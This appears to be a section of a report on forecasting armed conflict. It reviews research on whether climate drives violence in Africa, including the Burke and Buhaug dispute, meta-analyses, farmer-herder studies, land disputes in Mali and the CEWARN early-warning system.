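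Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Evaluation of the Water Peace Security (WPS) Partnership* (2025), which the Dutch foreign ministry commissioned, found the clearest local results in Kenya and Iraq and weaker ones in Mali and Ethiopia. It did not assess impact, and the financial data were too limited to judge whether the work was worth its cost. The evaluators found the global tool functional and its use documented, but could learn little about who used it and how, especially in the security sector. They supported continued funding if the partnership built a proper organisation, and left open whether to invest more in the tool.

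The work continues, although forecast bulletins have become harder to find. Water, Peace and Security's *News and Publications* lists one from August 2025 but no later ones through April 2026. The website now has a page for a "Causal Model" and model pages for seven world regions, including Europe and North America. Water, Peace and Security's *Moving towards water and peace* outlines plans to work in more African and Middle Eastern countries by 2030 and to develop new tools and datasets.

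### Projections to 2050

Recent deaths are of little use for forecasts decades ahead. In the earlier autoregressive example, the forecast falls from 10 to about 0.7 after a year and 0.05 after two. Chadefaux and Schincariol defend such models only for short-term forecasts, so their position is consistent with this argument. A forecast for 2050 has to use variables that researchers can project that far, such as population, income and rainfall.

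Climate researchers do this with two sets of scenarios. The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) describe possible futures for population and economic growth, and the representative concentration pathways (RCPs) describe different amounts of warming. Early conflict projections used only social and economic factors. Hoch and colleagues (2021) added rainfall, evaporation, floods and soil moisture. They fitted random forests to African data from 1995 to 2015, then replaced the observed inputs with projected ones up to 2050.

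Buhaug and von Uexkull (2022), two members of the team, describe the results in *Can we predict climate change impacts on future peace and security?* With rapid, sustainable growth and modest warming, conflict risk gradually declines across Africa. With slow growth, a fast-rising population and more warming, risk stays high in many of today's hot spots. Drying is associated with higher relative risk in the semi-arid Sahel but lower risk in the Horn of Africa and the south-west, and the team could not explain the difference. The water variables had much less influence than social and economic conditions.

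Conigliani, Costantini and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the climate-conflict risk in Africa along climate-related scenarios*, built in a more specific causal path. In their account, drought or excess rain in the growing season damages crops, which lowers farm incomes and raises food prices, and this can lead to violence there or in neighbouring areas. They divided Africa into 2,653 cells about 110 km wide and modelled the expected number of conflict events in each cell and year as

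E(Y) = (1 − π) × e^(α + Xβ)

where π is the probability that the cell is a place where conflict doesn't occur, such as an empty desert. X contains the climate, economic and other variables, β their weights, and α is a constant. If π is 0.8 and the exponential part equals 5, the model expects one event. The projection moves forward a year at a time, so that earlier violence can influence later violence.

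This model projected more conflict than previous studies, and even more when it included effects between neighbouring cells. Most of the climate effect came through water conditions in the growing season. The climate effect was stronger in scenarios with high inequality between places and intense use of resources. Projections can change this much with the choice of causal path, and the higher totals aren't evidence that this path is the right one.

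Buhaug and von Uexkull say their projections are not forecasts in the way weather forecasts are. They assume that the causal link between water conditions and conflict stays the same from 1995 to 2050. If farmers switch to crops that need less water, or if governments get better at settling land disputes, the link could weaken. The projections can't be evidence that drying will cause violence in the Sahel, because that link is one of the assumptions. Short-term forecasters can check their models against next month's deaths, but nobody can check these projections until much later.

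Because random forests average past cases, they can only treat soils drier than any in the training data like the driest soils in that data.

The economic scenarios may be too optimistic as well. Buhaug and von Uexkull point out that even the pessimistic pathway has the least developed countries' economies growing far faster than they have in recent decades. If poverty raises the risk of conflict, the conflict projections could be too low even if their climate assumptions are correct.

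## Climate as a cause of violence

The projections to 2050 assume that climate causes conflict. Researchers have disagreed since about 2009 about whether it does, how strong the effect is and which kinds of violence it influences.

### How heat and drought could lead to fighting

The main argument linking climate to violence is about income. According to *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025), a farmer whose crop has failed has less to lose by joining an armed group. Suppose farming normally earns a young man $60 a month and a militia offers him $45. If drought cuts his farm income to $30, the militia pays better. Bad harvests also shrink tax revenue, leaving the government less able to provide services or contain a rebellion. If one ethnic group depends on rain and another doesn't, drought widens the income gap between them and can create a grievance.

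Food is a second pathway. When harvests fail, food prices rise in towns too, and people who can't feed their families may decide a riot is worth the risk. A third is movement, as farmers leave for cities and herders take their animals onto other people's land. Some psychologists also say that heat itself makes people aggressive. Koubi cites an analysis of 38,870 baseball games in which pitchers hit more batters on hot days, but also a study of 15 American cities in which 94% of the correlations between temperature and crime were not statistically significant.

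The income pathway is hard to test because war also makes people poor. Some economists therefore use rainfall as an "instrument", something that affects incomes but that war cannot change. If conflict is more common after dry years, lost income may be the reason. But this method works only if rain affects conflict solely through income, and rain might also affect it in other ways, such as by making people move. Some researchers found that low rainfall slowed economic growth and raised the risk of conflict, while others found no significant connection.

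Plentiful rain can also lead to violence. In *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, Xie, Hao and colleagues describe cattle raiders who attack in wet periods because dense vegetation hides them and rain washes away their tracks. A model that assumes less rain means more danger everywhere would wrongly predict a lower risk of these raids in wet periods.

### Burke and Buhaug on African civil wars

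In 2009 the economist Marshall Burke and four colleagues published *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*, which compared civil wars south of the Sahara with temperature and rainfall between 1981 and 2002. Wars were significantly more likely in warmer-than-average years. According to Stanford FSI's *FSE study finds climate change could boost incidence of civil war*, an extra 1°C in a given year raised the incidence of war by nearly 50%. Incidence covers wars that began that year and wars already under way. A country with a 10% chance of being at war in a normal year would have about a 15% chance in a year 1°C warmer.

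Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at PRIO, replied in 2010 with *Climate not to blame for African civil wars*. The two sides used similar records and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they made different choices about what to count and what to control for. Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Climate and Civil War*, reran their analysis to answer him. In simplified form, their model is

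W_it = βT_it + γR_it + c_i + d_i t + ε_it

where W_it is 1 if country i had a large civil war in year t and 0 if it didn't. T is temperature, R is rainfall, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. β is the effect of temperature that they wanted to estimate. The constant c_i, which economists call a fixed effect, is different for each country, and d_i t is a trend over time.

The model includes fixed effects because hotter countries tend to be poorer and less democratic. If a model leaves out poverty, its estimate of the effect of heat could include the effect of poverty, an error called omitted-variable bias. With a constant for each country, the model compares Chad in a hot year with Chad in an ordinary year, rather than with a cooler, richer country. The trend similarly accounts for slow changes over time. The estimate then depends on whether a year was unusually hot for that country,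 which is close to random.

| Choice | Burke and colleagues (2009) | Alternative | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Fixed effects and trends | No fixed effects, or last year's income added | Buhaug found no robust effect of temperature |
| Rainfall data | One standard dataset | The dataset Buhaug preferred | Temperature effect about twice as large |
| Conflict measure | Every year with over 1,000 battle deaths | First year of such a war | Similar effect |
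| Conflict measure | Every year with over 1,000 battle deaths | Wars with at least 25 deaths | Weaker effect |
| Period | 1981–2002 | 2003–2008 | No significant effect |

Burke and colleagues have the better argument about controls. Dropping the fixed effects brings back the bias they were meant to remove. If heat leads to war by making farmers poorer, adding income as a control hides that effect, because the model then compares hot and cool years at the same level of income. But fixed effects also absorb the influence of anything that rarely changes, such as a long-established democracy, so the model can't show whether temperature matters more or less than those things.

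No single measure of conflict is correct. If a war kills 400 people in its first year, 1,500 in its second and 700 in its third, Burke's measure counts only the second year, while a threshold of 25 deaths counts all three. Buhaug preferred to count the onset of any war that eventually kills 1,000 people, which here means only the first year. Burke and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that drought may turn a small rebellion into a large one, and that large wars matter most to policymakers. Their argument is reasonable, but the measure makes their finding narrower than the title of the 2009 paper suggests. They also acknowledge that climate seems to have little effect on civil wars outside Africa.

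Burke and colleagues themselves reported the most damaging result, which came from changing the period studied. They suggest that Africa had become less sensitive to heat because income per person grew six times as fast in 2003–2008 as in 1981–2002 and governments had become more democratic, but they admit that the reasons are unclear. Six years with few large wars is also a small sample, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

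### The forecast for 2030

In the 2009 paper, Burke and colleagues also combined their estimate with temperature projections from 20 climate models and calculated that the incidence of civil war in Africa could be about 55% higher in 2030 than in 1990. That would mean some 390,000 additional battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones.

The forecast depended on the 1981–2002 relationship between temperature and conflict lasting until 2030. Within a year of publication, its own authors had found that the relationship was weakening. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* recounts one of Buhaug's criticisms, that temperatures kept rising after 2000 while conflict in Africa became less common.

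*Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that conflict has increased in recent years, especially in vulnerable parts of Africa and the Middle East, and that there were a record 61 civil and interstate conflicts worldwide in 2024. That total doesn't show that the forecast was right, because it includes conflicts anywhere in the world with as few as 25 deaths a year, while the forecast was about wars south of the Sahara with more than 1,000.

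The number of wars in 2030 can't by itself confirm or refute the forecast, which estimates what warming would add if nothing else changed. A wave of coups could raise the number of wars by 55% regardless of the weather, and rapid economic growth could keep it down even if heat does cause wars. Defense One's *Climate Change Is Increasing the Risk of War in Africa* (2016) reported a later estimate, by Tamma Carleton and Solomon Hsiang, that warming since 1980 had already raised the risk of conflict in the region by 11%. Carleton and Hsiang used data from the 2009 study, so their figure is not an independent check on it.

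### Averaging the studies

Hsiang, Burke and Edward Miguel tried to settle the question in 2013 with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. They used about 60 studies of violence, from assaults to civil wars, including 21 on modern conflict between groups. To make the results comparable, they measured weather in standard deviations, which are based on how much conditions in a place usually vary. One standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised the risk of conflict between groups by about 11% on average.

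Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all*, objected to how the three had chosen their studies. They said the selection rules excluded papers that re-examined a previously reported link. If one paper finds an effect and a second finds that it disappears under closer study, leaving out the second makes the average too high. They also argued that many of the studies used overlapping African data, so the 21 results provided less evidence than 21 independent ones would. Finally, they doubted that one average could describe such different kinds of conflict.

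Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that they had left out only exact replications, to avoid counting the same result twice, and that their sample included Buhaug's 2010 paper. To test how much missing studies could matter, they added copies of the most negative result in their sample. It came from *Climate Wars* (Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug, 2012), which mapped droughts and civil war onsets across Africa and found little connection, even after accounting for whether the people affected were politically marginalised. Adding five copies left the average effect at 10.4%, and adding 20 lowered it to 8.2%. It took more than 80 copies to make the average statistically indistinguishable from zero.

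This is strong evidence against the idea that missing studies created the whole effect, but weaker evidence against the 21 published estimates themselves being too high. Hsiang and colleagues used the climate variable that each paper presented as its main result. Researchers who try both temperature and rainfall, from the current and previous year, and then feature whichever gives the strongest result will tend to overstate the effect.

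Buhaug and colleagues had also run their own version of the meta-analysis and found no clear effect. Hsiang and colleagues found mistakes in it, including a text search that mishandled capital and small letters and so dropped a large temperature effect. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) acknowledged a minor coding error but stood by their objections. When Hsiang and colleagues corrected the analysis, kept their critics' choice of studies and added the effects from the same year and the next, they got an average effect of 4.1% for all climate variables and 11.2% for temperature alone. So the choice of studies and time lags could shrink the overall effect by more than half without removing it, and the evidence was firmer for heat than for climate in general.

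The effect also varies widely between places. Hsiang and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation about two-thirds as large as the average. If the effects follow a bell curve around the 11% average, about a third of settings would have an effect below 4% or above 18%. An official in Benue could not tell from the average how large the effect is there.

### What eleven experts concluded

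*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) brought the two sides together. Three facilitators recruited 11 of the most experienced and most cited researchers in the field, including Burke and Buhaug. Each expert gave numerical estimates in an individual interview lasting six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days to discuss them. Asking people separately before they meet makes it harder for a confident colleague to sway the rest.

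All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%. They ranked low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence as the most influential of 16 possible drivers. They ranked climate low but judged its influence to be the most uncertain of the 16.

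The experts had little confidence in any particular pathway from climate to conflict. They judged that climate acts most readily through economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, but neither ranked among the most influential causes of conflict. The four main drivers were not very sensitive to climate.

On average, the experts thought climate had substantially raised the risk in about 5% of conflicts so far. They put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% if the world warms by 2°C above pre-industrial levels and 26% at 4°C, assuming societies stay as they are now. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. A person can therefore believe climate explains little of today's violence and still worry about its future effects.

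However, expert judgement isn't new evidence. The 11 experts had read much the same research and written some of it, so any bias in that research would carry over into their estimates.

### Where researchers look

In a 2018 review of the field, Adams and colleagues found that researchers disproportionately studied places that were already violent and places that were easy to work in. Choosing cases for convenience is known as the streetlight effect. A country's exposure to climate change had much less influence on whether researchers studied it. Mach and colleagues raise a related concern, that researchers have concentrated on cases where climate variability led to conflict and neglected those where people cooperated or stayed at peace.

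Suppose killings occur in 20 of 100 districts with drought and in 20 of 100 districts with normal rain. Drought makes no difference in this example. But someone who visits only the 20 violent dry districts will find drought in every case, and will probably also meet residents who can explain how it led to the killings. They could have avoided the mistake by also looking at the 80 dry districts without killings.

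Even if a forecasting model is trained on every district, including peaceful ones, it can still inherit this error through the people who build it. They take their input variables from the literature, so they may collect detailed rainfall data for the Sahel but nothing on how neighbouring communities settle disputes. If they also build in the assumption that drought raises risk, the model will give false alarms in dry places that have effective ways of keeping the peace. It may also miss violence in countries that few researchers have visited, where the causes could be different.

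### Separating drought from existing risk

*Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) covers the whole world, divided into grid cells, from 1991 to 2015 instead of selecting cases. It examines where drought makes violence worse, and by how much.

Michelini defined a drought as a period at least one standard deviation drier than normal for that place and season, based on rainfall and evaporation. Droughts defined this way are about equally common in Norway and Niger, whereas a simple measure of dryness would mark out the Sahel and so also track the region's poverty and weak governments.

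The next step was to estimate each cell's baseline risk, the chance that it would have conflict if there were no drought. A random forest calculated this from conflict history and 66 social, political and geographic variables, with drought set to zero. Michelini then modelled the number of battle deaths. The model first allows for cells where conflict is practically impossible. For the others, the expected number of deaths λ follows

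log(λ) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂W + β₃WX + γ + δ

W is 1 during a drought and 0 otherwise. X is the baseline risk and other local conditions, measured a year earlier so that the drought can't have changed them. γ and δ adjust for the cell and year. The key coefficient, β₃, measures how much the effect of drought changes with local conditions. If it is zero, drought has the same proportional effect everywhere.

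Results in this field often depend on technical choices, so Michelini repeated the analysis for eight regions, three types of conflict, four sizes of grid cell and 14 combinations of period length and delay. That makes 1,344 versions, of which about 910 had enough conflict data to produce a result.

In nearly all versions, the effect of drought on the number of deaths varied between places, but it was hard to find out what it varied with. Baseline risk was the most consistent factor, but it was statistically significant in only 17.7% of versions, at a threshold that chance alone would pass about 10% of the time. No other variable was significant in more than 10% of versions. Infant mortality, population and democracy, which earlier researchers had singled out, seemed to matter mainly because they contribute to baseline risk.

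The remaining effect was small. In the typical version, each extra percentage point of baseline risk added 0.25 percentage points to the effect of drought on deaths. If a drought left the death toll unchanged in a district with a baseline risk of 10%, it would raise the toll from 100 to about 108 in a district with a baseline risk of 40%. In at least a quarter of versions the estimate was negative, meaning that drought added less to the violence in riskier places. Michelini concludes that drought plays only a small role in armed conflict, and that ordinary conflict prevention may also reduce the violence linked to drought.

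*Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning* (2022) supports the same conclusion, but only for prediction. In its global model, stable background conditions accounted for more than 96% of the result and unusual weather for about 2.5%.

Michelini's result has limits too. Measuring drought against local norms captures bad years but reveals little about gradual warming. The UCDP data leave out clashes without deaths and under-record clashes in rural areas, where drought might matter most. Baseline risk also includes conflict history, so if a drought in 1995 started a feud that was still killing people in 2005, the study would count those later deaths as part of the baseline risk.

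### Herders, farmers and the newest evidence

The best recent evidence for a large effect comes from places where herders and farmers live side by side. Eberle, Rohner and Thoenig published *Heat and Hate*, a study of climate and farmer-herder conflict in Africa, in 2025. Koubi reports the main estimate from a 2020 version, in which a 1°C rise increased the likelihood of conflict by 54% in areas where the two groups overlap and by 17% elsewhere.

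These are relative increases, and local violence is usually rare. At the 3% base rate that Mittermaier and Gottwick found for communal violence in West Africa, a 54% increase would raise the risk to 4.6%, and a 17% increase would raise it to 3.5%. That is a serious difference across thousands of villages, but most places in both kinds of area would stay peaceful in a hot year.

Both findings can be right. Michelini studied drought, while *Heat and Hate* concerns temperature. Michelini also reported only patterns that held across regions and types of conflict, so a strong effect confined to the mixed farming and herding areas of Africa could be real but absent from those results. For Nigeria's Middle Belt, *Heat and Hate* is more relevant because it is the narrower study.

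The Joint Research Centre's 2026 brief rates how well the evidence supports the main claims. It gives high confidence to claims with robust evidence and broad agreement among researchers, and low confidence to claims that lack one or both. Buhaug and Nina von Uexkull, who are both participants in the debate, wrote the brief, and it is not an official position of the European Commission.

| Claim in the Joint Research Centre's brief | Confidence |
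|---|---|
| Whether and how climate affects conflict depends on the society it hits | High |
| Poverty, bad government, past violence and similar conditions have had larger direct effects than climate variability | High |
| Climate affects the course of existing conflicts more than the outbreak of new ones | Medium |
| Climate matters more for local violence, such as communal fighting, than for major wars | Medium |
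| Lost income, scarce resources and food shortages are plausible pathways | Medium |
| More warming, slower development and faster population growth mean more conflict in the long term | Medium |
| Climate change may raise the risk of war between states | Low |
| Lessons from past research may stop applying in a much warmer world | Low |

If the fourth claim is right, Burke and Buhaug were arguing about the kind of conflict where climate matters least. VIEWS results for state-based conflict would also be a poor guide to whether climate data would help forecast fighting between communities.

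The brief casts doubt on migration as a pathway from climate to violence. In Syria, the best-known example, a severe drought drove many farmers into the cities before the civil war began in 2011. Von Uexkull and Buhaug find little evidence that the drought or the displaced farmers were important in the protests, which were about politics. They blame the government's violent response for turning the protests into a war. Xie and colleagues are less dismissive and cite recent work in which low rainfall was one of several causes, though probably not a major one.

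Writing about Nigeria's north-east has become more cautious as well. According to *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region* (2025), authors before 2012 tended to describe climate as a more or less direct cause of conflict, while recent ones also consider corruption, population pressure and food prices.

Von Uexkull and Buhaug make one exception to their doubts about migration, for pastoral regions such as the Sahel. Herders there have to move to keep their animals alive, and they often fight with farmers over the land and water along the way.

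## Land and local government as causes of violence

Many researchers who work in the Sahel agree that herders and farmers fight over land and water, but doubt that drought is the main reason. They put more weight on who controls the land and whether anyone can settle a dispute over it.

In a normal year, farmers and herders can share the same land. Farmers grow crops in the wet season while herders graze their animals on poorer land elsewhere. After the harvest, the herders bring their animals to the empty fields to feed, and the animals leave manure. This seasonal movement, called transhumance, needs open routes between the fields and an agreement about when the animals may come.

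### Cattle routes and court rulings in Mali

In March 2019, Dogon gunmen killed 175 Fulani villagers in Ogossagou, in central Mali. The Dogon are mostly farmers and the Fulani mostly herders. Journalists blamed the killings on ethnic hatred, population growth and climate change. *Fulani-Dogon Killings in Mali* (Benjaminsen and Ba, 2021) traces the violence to a long contest over the surrounding plains.

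Fulani controlled those plains in the 19th century, and most Dogon lived on a rocky escarpment above the plains. Under French rule the Dogon felt safe enough to move down and farm. Their population grew from about 100,000 in the early 20th century to about 875,000 in 2009, and in the 1990s ploughs let families double or triple the size of their fields. After independence the government encouraged farmers to clear land without asking the traditional chiefs. The law recognised customary rights to farmland but not to pasture, so herders had little legal protection when farmers turned their grazing land into fields.

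At Tolodié, a livestock programme funded mainly by the World Bank dug a well for herders. The water also attracted farmers, who turned the pasture into fields within a few years. Officials agreed to reserve some grazing for milk cows, but farmers kept planting there. A herders' leader took the case to court and won in 2002. Officials never enforced the ruling, and Benjaminsen and Ba attribute this failure to corruption. That August, somebody killed a farmer who was still cultivating the reserve, and Dogon men then killed the herders' village chief and seven other people. In 2017, another farmer extended his fields into the reserve and was murdered. Dogon attackers killed 40 Fulani in revenge, and Fulani killed six Dogon the next day.

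None of these steps required a drought. Similarly, the quarrel in the village of Sari began when farms blocked a cattle route. Courts sided with the herders, but the dispute continued, and in May 2012 Dogon attackers killed 21 villagers and burned 350 huts. A senior Fulani chief had refused the village chief's request for help, which pushed many herders towards jihadist groups.

In *Why do pastoralists in Mali join jihadist groups?*, Benjaminsen and Ba (2018) argue that herders joined jihadist groups largely because they were tired of a corrupt state and liked what the jihadists promised them. The forest service, for instance, charged fines that were very high by Malian standards. The Conversation reported that jihadists or local people had killed at least ten state foresters in the region between 2012 and 2016.

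The jihadists soon had land disputes of their own. One group, Katiba Macina, abolished grazing fees in the Niger delta in 2016 and brought back smaller ones in 2019. Herders from the drylands refused to pay and joined a rival group, and fighting between the two groups killed 120 fighters in the first five months of 2020.

Land disputes explain the hostility between the groups better than they explain why so many people died in one morning. Benjaminsen and Ba explain the death toll by pointing to the war between the state and the jihadists. The government began supplying a Dogon militia with automatic rifles and grenade launchers in 2018, and the militia attacked Fulani villages as if everyone in them were a jihadist.

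Their evidence comes from earlier research, 16 interviews and a network of 20 local observers who report weekly. Ba is Fulani, and the two men acknowledge that this could bias the analysis, so they checked their account with people from several groups. A bigger problem is that they chose cases where people had already been killed, so they can't say how often a blocked route leads to killing. They cite other research that farmers and herders in the Sahel cooperate more than they fight and settle most of their disputes peacefully.

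In a broader test, *Does Climate Change Drive Land-Use Conflicts in the Sahel?* (Benjaminsen, Alinon and colleagues, 2012) compared 820 land-use conflicts in central Mali between 1992 and 2009 with weather records. It found little sign that climate was an important driver. It attributed the conflicts to farms that blocked herders' movements, corrupt officials, and a political vacuum in the early 1990s that people exploited to seize land. But most land-use conflicts do not involve killing, and weather could affect how violent disputes become without affecting their number.

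Benjaminsen, Eyebiyi and Poudiougou (2026), in *Land, violent conflicts and migration*, extend the argument to 12 case studies in Mali, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Cameroon and Chad. They conclude that losing land drives people to migrate or join armed groups, and that climate and population growth play minor roles. But half of the studies were commissioned with a shared theory about dispossession, which made them likely to find it.

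These researchers also note that rainfall in the Sahel has partly recovered since the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s, and that satellite images show more vegetation. Others point out that rainfall stayed below its long-run average in 36 of the 47 years after 1970. Both are true because the recovery started from a very low point. International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, adds that some of the fighting is over plentiful resources in places where no authority has the ability or legitimacy to mediate.

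### When two authorities can rule on the same field

Kristine Eck's *The law of the land* (2014) explains why an ineffective legal system might lead to violence. In much of West Africa, both customary chiefs and state courts can decide who owns a field. If a farmer expects to win in court and a herder expects to win before the chief, each has a reason to reject the authority the other prefers. Neither can predict which ruling will hold, so taking the land by force becomes more attractive. The risk of violence is greatest where the two sides belong to different identity groups, because each may expect the other's chief to be biased.

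Eck used data on communal violence in West Africa from 1990 to 2009 to test whether competing jurisdictions make communal conflict over land more likely. They raised the likelihood by 200–350%. If the yearly risk were 2% in a country with one clear authority, it would be 6–9% in a country with competing authorities.

That is a large difference, but West Africa has only about 16 countries and their land laws rarely change, so the result depends mostly on comparing a few countries with one another. Those with competing authorities may also differ in other ways. A clear ruling is also not enough. In Tolodié, the herders won in court, but nobody removed the farmers.

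In Nigeria, a 1978 law put land under the control of state governors, but in many villages chiefs still decide who may farm or graze. A herding family that crosses several states may need permission from a different authority at each stop.

### Drought in the herders' territory

*Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Nunn, 2024), a large statistical study of climate and land, examines what happens when wet-season pasture fails. Herders may then have to reach farms before the harvest, when their animals can trample and eat the crops.

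They divided Africa into cells about 55 km wide and matched each one to the nearest neighbouring ethnic group. In simplified form, their model for 1989–2018 is

C_it = γ₀R_it + γ₁(R_it × P_i) + controls + c_i + k_jt + ε_it

C_it is 1 if cell i had conflict in year t and 0 otherwise. R is rainfall in the neighbouring group's territory, in centimetres a month. P is the share of that group's living that comes from migratory herding, so it is zero for a settled group. The fixed effects are c_i for each cell and k_jt for each country j in each year. The country-year effects account for national shocks such as a coup.

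The estimates from UCDP data are −0.0005 for γ₀ and −0.011 for γ₁. A drop of 1 cm a month in the neighbours' rainfall therefore raises a cell's risk of conflict by about 1.15 percentage points if the neighbours live entirely from migratory herding, and by 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, if they are settled. For a typical herding group, a drop of one standard deviation in rainfall raised the risk in a nearby cell from 3.5% to 4.3%, an increase of 24%. With ACLED's broader records, the proportional effect was a little over a third as large.

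McGuirk and Nunn tested several other predictions of the early-migration explanation, and the results together are unlikely to be a coincidence. The extra conflict occurred mainly on farmland, and the effect was about twice as large in the growing season as in the dry season. Groups that moved without herds, or kept herds without moving, had no such effect on their neighbours. Satellite measures of plant growth gave similar results to rainfall, while temperature, which matters less for plant growth in Africa, had no clear effect. Controlling for each group's religion barely changed the estimates.

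Rainfall in the cell itself also had no clear effect, so a forecasting model that uses only local rainfall would miss drought's contribution to the violence. Some of the herders in central Mali come from elsewhere, which may also help explain why Benjaminsen and colleagues found so little connection between disputes there and the local weather.

McGuirk and Nunn then asked whether the effect depends on politics. They scored each ethnic group's national power from 0, for a group shut out of government, to 5, for one with a monopoly. They calculated the herders' share as

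Σ(P × power) / Σ(power)

adding up over all the groups in a country. Suppose a country has a farming group with a score of 3, and a herding group with a score of 2 that gets 80% of its living from migratory herding. The herders' share is 1.6/5, or 0.32. If the government excludes the herders, the share falls to zero.

Where herders had no share of power, a drop of one standard deviation in rainfall increased conflict by 58% in the UCDP data and 82% in the ACLED data. Where their share was about 0.30, higher than in nine-tenths of cases, the effect was close to zero. A government that includes herders may be more willing to protect their routes. But McGuirk and Nunn call this result "merely correlational", and countries where herders are powerful are unusual in other ways. For example, Mauritania, where herders have the highest share, is mostly desert.

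Other policies did not seem to help. Drought had a larger effect on violence in countries with more protected conservation land, probably because rangers keep herds out and the animals end up on farms elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper by McGuirk and Nunn reported that irrigation projects reduced the effect, but the later analysis found no evidence that any type of agricultural aid did.

### Heat where herders and farmers mix

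The other study, *Heat and Hate* (Eberle, Rohner and Thoenig, 2023), looks at places where the two groups already live side by side. It used ACLED data for 1997–2014 and the same cell size, and classed a cell as mixed if it had at least one traditionally nomadic group and one settled group. Mixed cells made up 13% of Africa's cells but had 31% of the deaths.

An extra 1°C raised the yearly risk of conflict by 4.3 percentage points in mixed cells and 1.4 points in other cells. The average risk is 8%, so these are the 54% and 17% increases that Koubi cites from an earlier version of the study. But a year 1°C hotter than normal is rare, since annual temperatures in a cell usually vary by only about a third of a degree. A more typical hot year would raise the risk in a mixed cell by about 1.5 points, or 19%, which is close to McGuirk and Nunn's 24% for a typical dry year.

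Herders and farmers also differ in customs and may have old grievances, so the result could reflect culture more than land. To separate the two explanations, Eberle and colleagues identified cells on today's boundary between farmland and open range, where both groups can use the same ground. In mixed cells on that boundary, an extra 1°C raised the risk of conflict by about 11 points. In mixed cells away from it, the increase was about 2 points, which was not clearly different from the increase in other cells. Living near a different group seems to matter mainly when both want the same land.

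Eberle and colleagues also compared countries by how well they protect property rights and resolve land disputes. In mixed cells, an extra 1°C raised the risk by 4.9 points in countries with weak protection and by only 0.2 points in those with strong protection. A stricter test, limited to places within 75 km of a border, showed a similar pattern. But they advise caution, because countries with good land institutions also tend to be richer and better governed. Federal countries also appeared less sensitive to heat, but that result disappeared when the analysis included the other institutions, and Nigeria, a federal country, has some of the worst farmer-herder violence in Africa.

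McGuirk and Nunn studied weather in the territory herders leave and found an effect of rainfall but not temperature. Eberle and colleagues studied weather in places that herders and farmers share and found an effect of temperature but no short-run effect of rainfall. These results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern weather in different places, but it would be reassuring to see one dataset reproduce both, especially since researchers can choose among so many measures of weather.

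### Climate acting through land

If drought leads to killings only where farms have blocked the cattle routes, it makes little sense to ask whether climate or land is the real cause. Suppose districts have these yearly risks of a deadly clash:

| | Normal rain | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Route open | 2% | 2% |
| Route blocked | 3% | 8% |

In a district with a blocked route during a drought, normal rain would have lowered the risk of violence from 8% to 3%, and an open route would have lowered it to 2%. The drought therefore accounts for five of the eight percentage points and the blocked route for six, which adds up to eleven. Both drive the violence, but there is no single correct way to divide the eight points between them, because most of the danger comes from their combination.

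Researchers still disagree about how much climate contributes to the violence. Benjaminsen and colleagues think it is a minor influence, while McGuirk and Nunn estimate that conflict involving jihadists would have been 31% lower if rainfall had been one standard deviation higher throughout the period. The statistical work suggests that dry years add to the number of killings across a continent, but mainly where herders have little political power. It is better evidence on that question than the fieldwork in Mali, which is better evidence of how particular quarrels turned into killings.

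### Why models contain so little about land

Forecasters can add data on rainfall to a model much more easily than data on land. McGuirk and Nunn took their rainfall data from a global network of about 85,000 gauges. Satellites have measured plant growth everywhere each week since 1999, at a resolution of 1 km. Monthly temperature records cover every grid cell in Africa.

Nothing similar exists for land. Only a few small studies have mapped the routes that herders take. Both teams identified herding groups using an atlas of ethnic customs published in 1967. Eberle and colleagues measured land disputes with a single 2014 score for each country, so every district in Nigeria has the same score. The scores came from a World Bank report on business conditions that the bank has since discontinued. No global dataset would show that officials in Tolodié had ignored a court ruling.

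Poor measurement makes a cause look weaker than it is. In a simple regression with random measurement error,

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + N)

where V is the real variation in the cause and N is the variation due to error. If half the variation in a land index is error, the estimated effect will be half the true one. A well-measured variable that moves with land disputes, such as rainfall or past deaths, can then get some of the credit.

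When a model gains little from governance data, as Mittermaier and Gottwick's did in West Africa once it included conflict history, poor data may be the reason. But it would be wrong to assume that better data would show land to be the main cause, because nobody has collected enough to know.

### Field monitors in East Africa

One early-warning system tried to use people to fill this gap. IGAD, a bloc of East African governments, set up the Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism (CEWARN) in 2002. It first covered conflicts among herding communities in border areas, including the Karamoja region where Uganda, Kenya, Ethiopia and what is now South Sudan meet. Cattle raids there often cross borders, and governments found them a less sensitive subject than rebellions or elections.

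CEWARN recruited local field monitors, who filled in two kinds of standard form. After a raid or clash, they recorded where it happened, which communities took part, how many people died and how many animals the raiders took. They also filed regular reports on conditions between attacks, such as unusual herd movements, access to pasture and water, trade between communities and peace meetings. National coordinators checked the reports, and analysts used them to write updates and alerts. Units of officials and civil society groups in each country were then supposed to respond, for example by sending elders or police.

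Meier, Bond and Bond (2007) combined the monitors' reports from Karamoja with data on rainfall and vegetation. Violence increased when communities behaved more aggressively, held fewer peace initiatives and exchanged less with each other, particularly when vegetation was thick enough to hide raiders. Only people on the ground could have noticed that two communities had stopped trading, although satellites could have recorded the vegetation.

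Reviews of CEWARN have generally rated its reporting above its response. The national units were often slow and short of money, while a raid can be over in hours. The effect of a warning could also depend on a government that had little interest in remote herding areas. CEWARN later created a fund for quick local responses, and from 2012 it expanded to other kinds of conflict.

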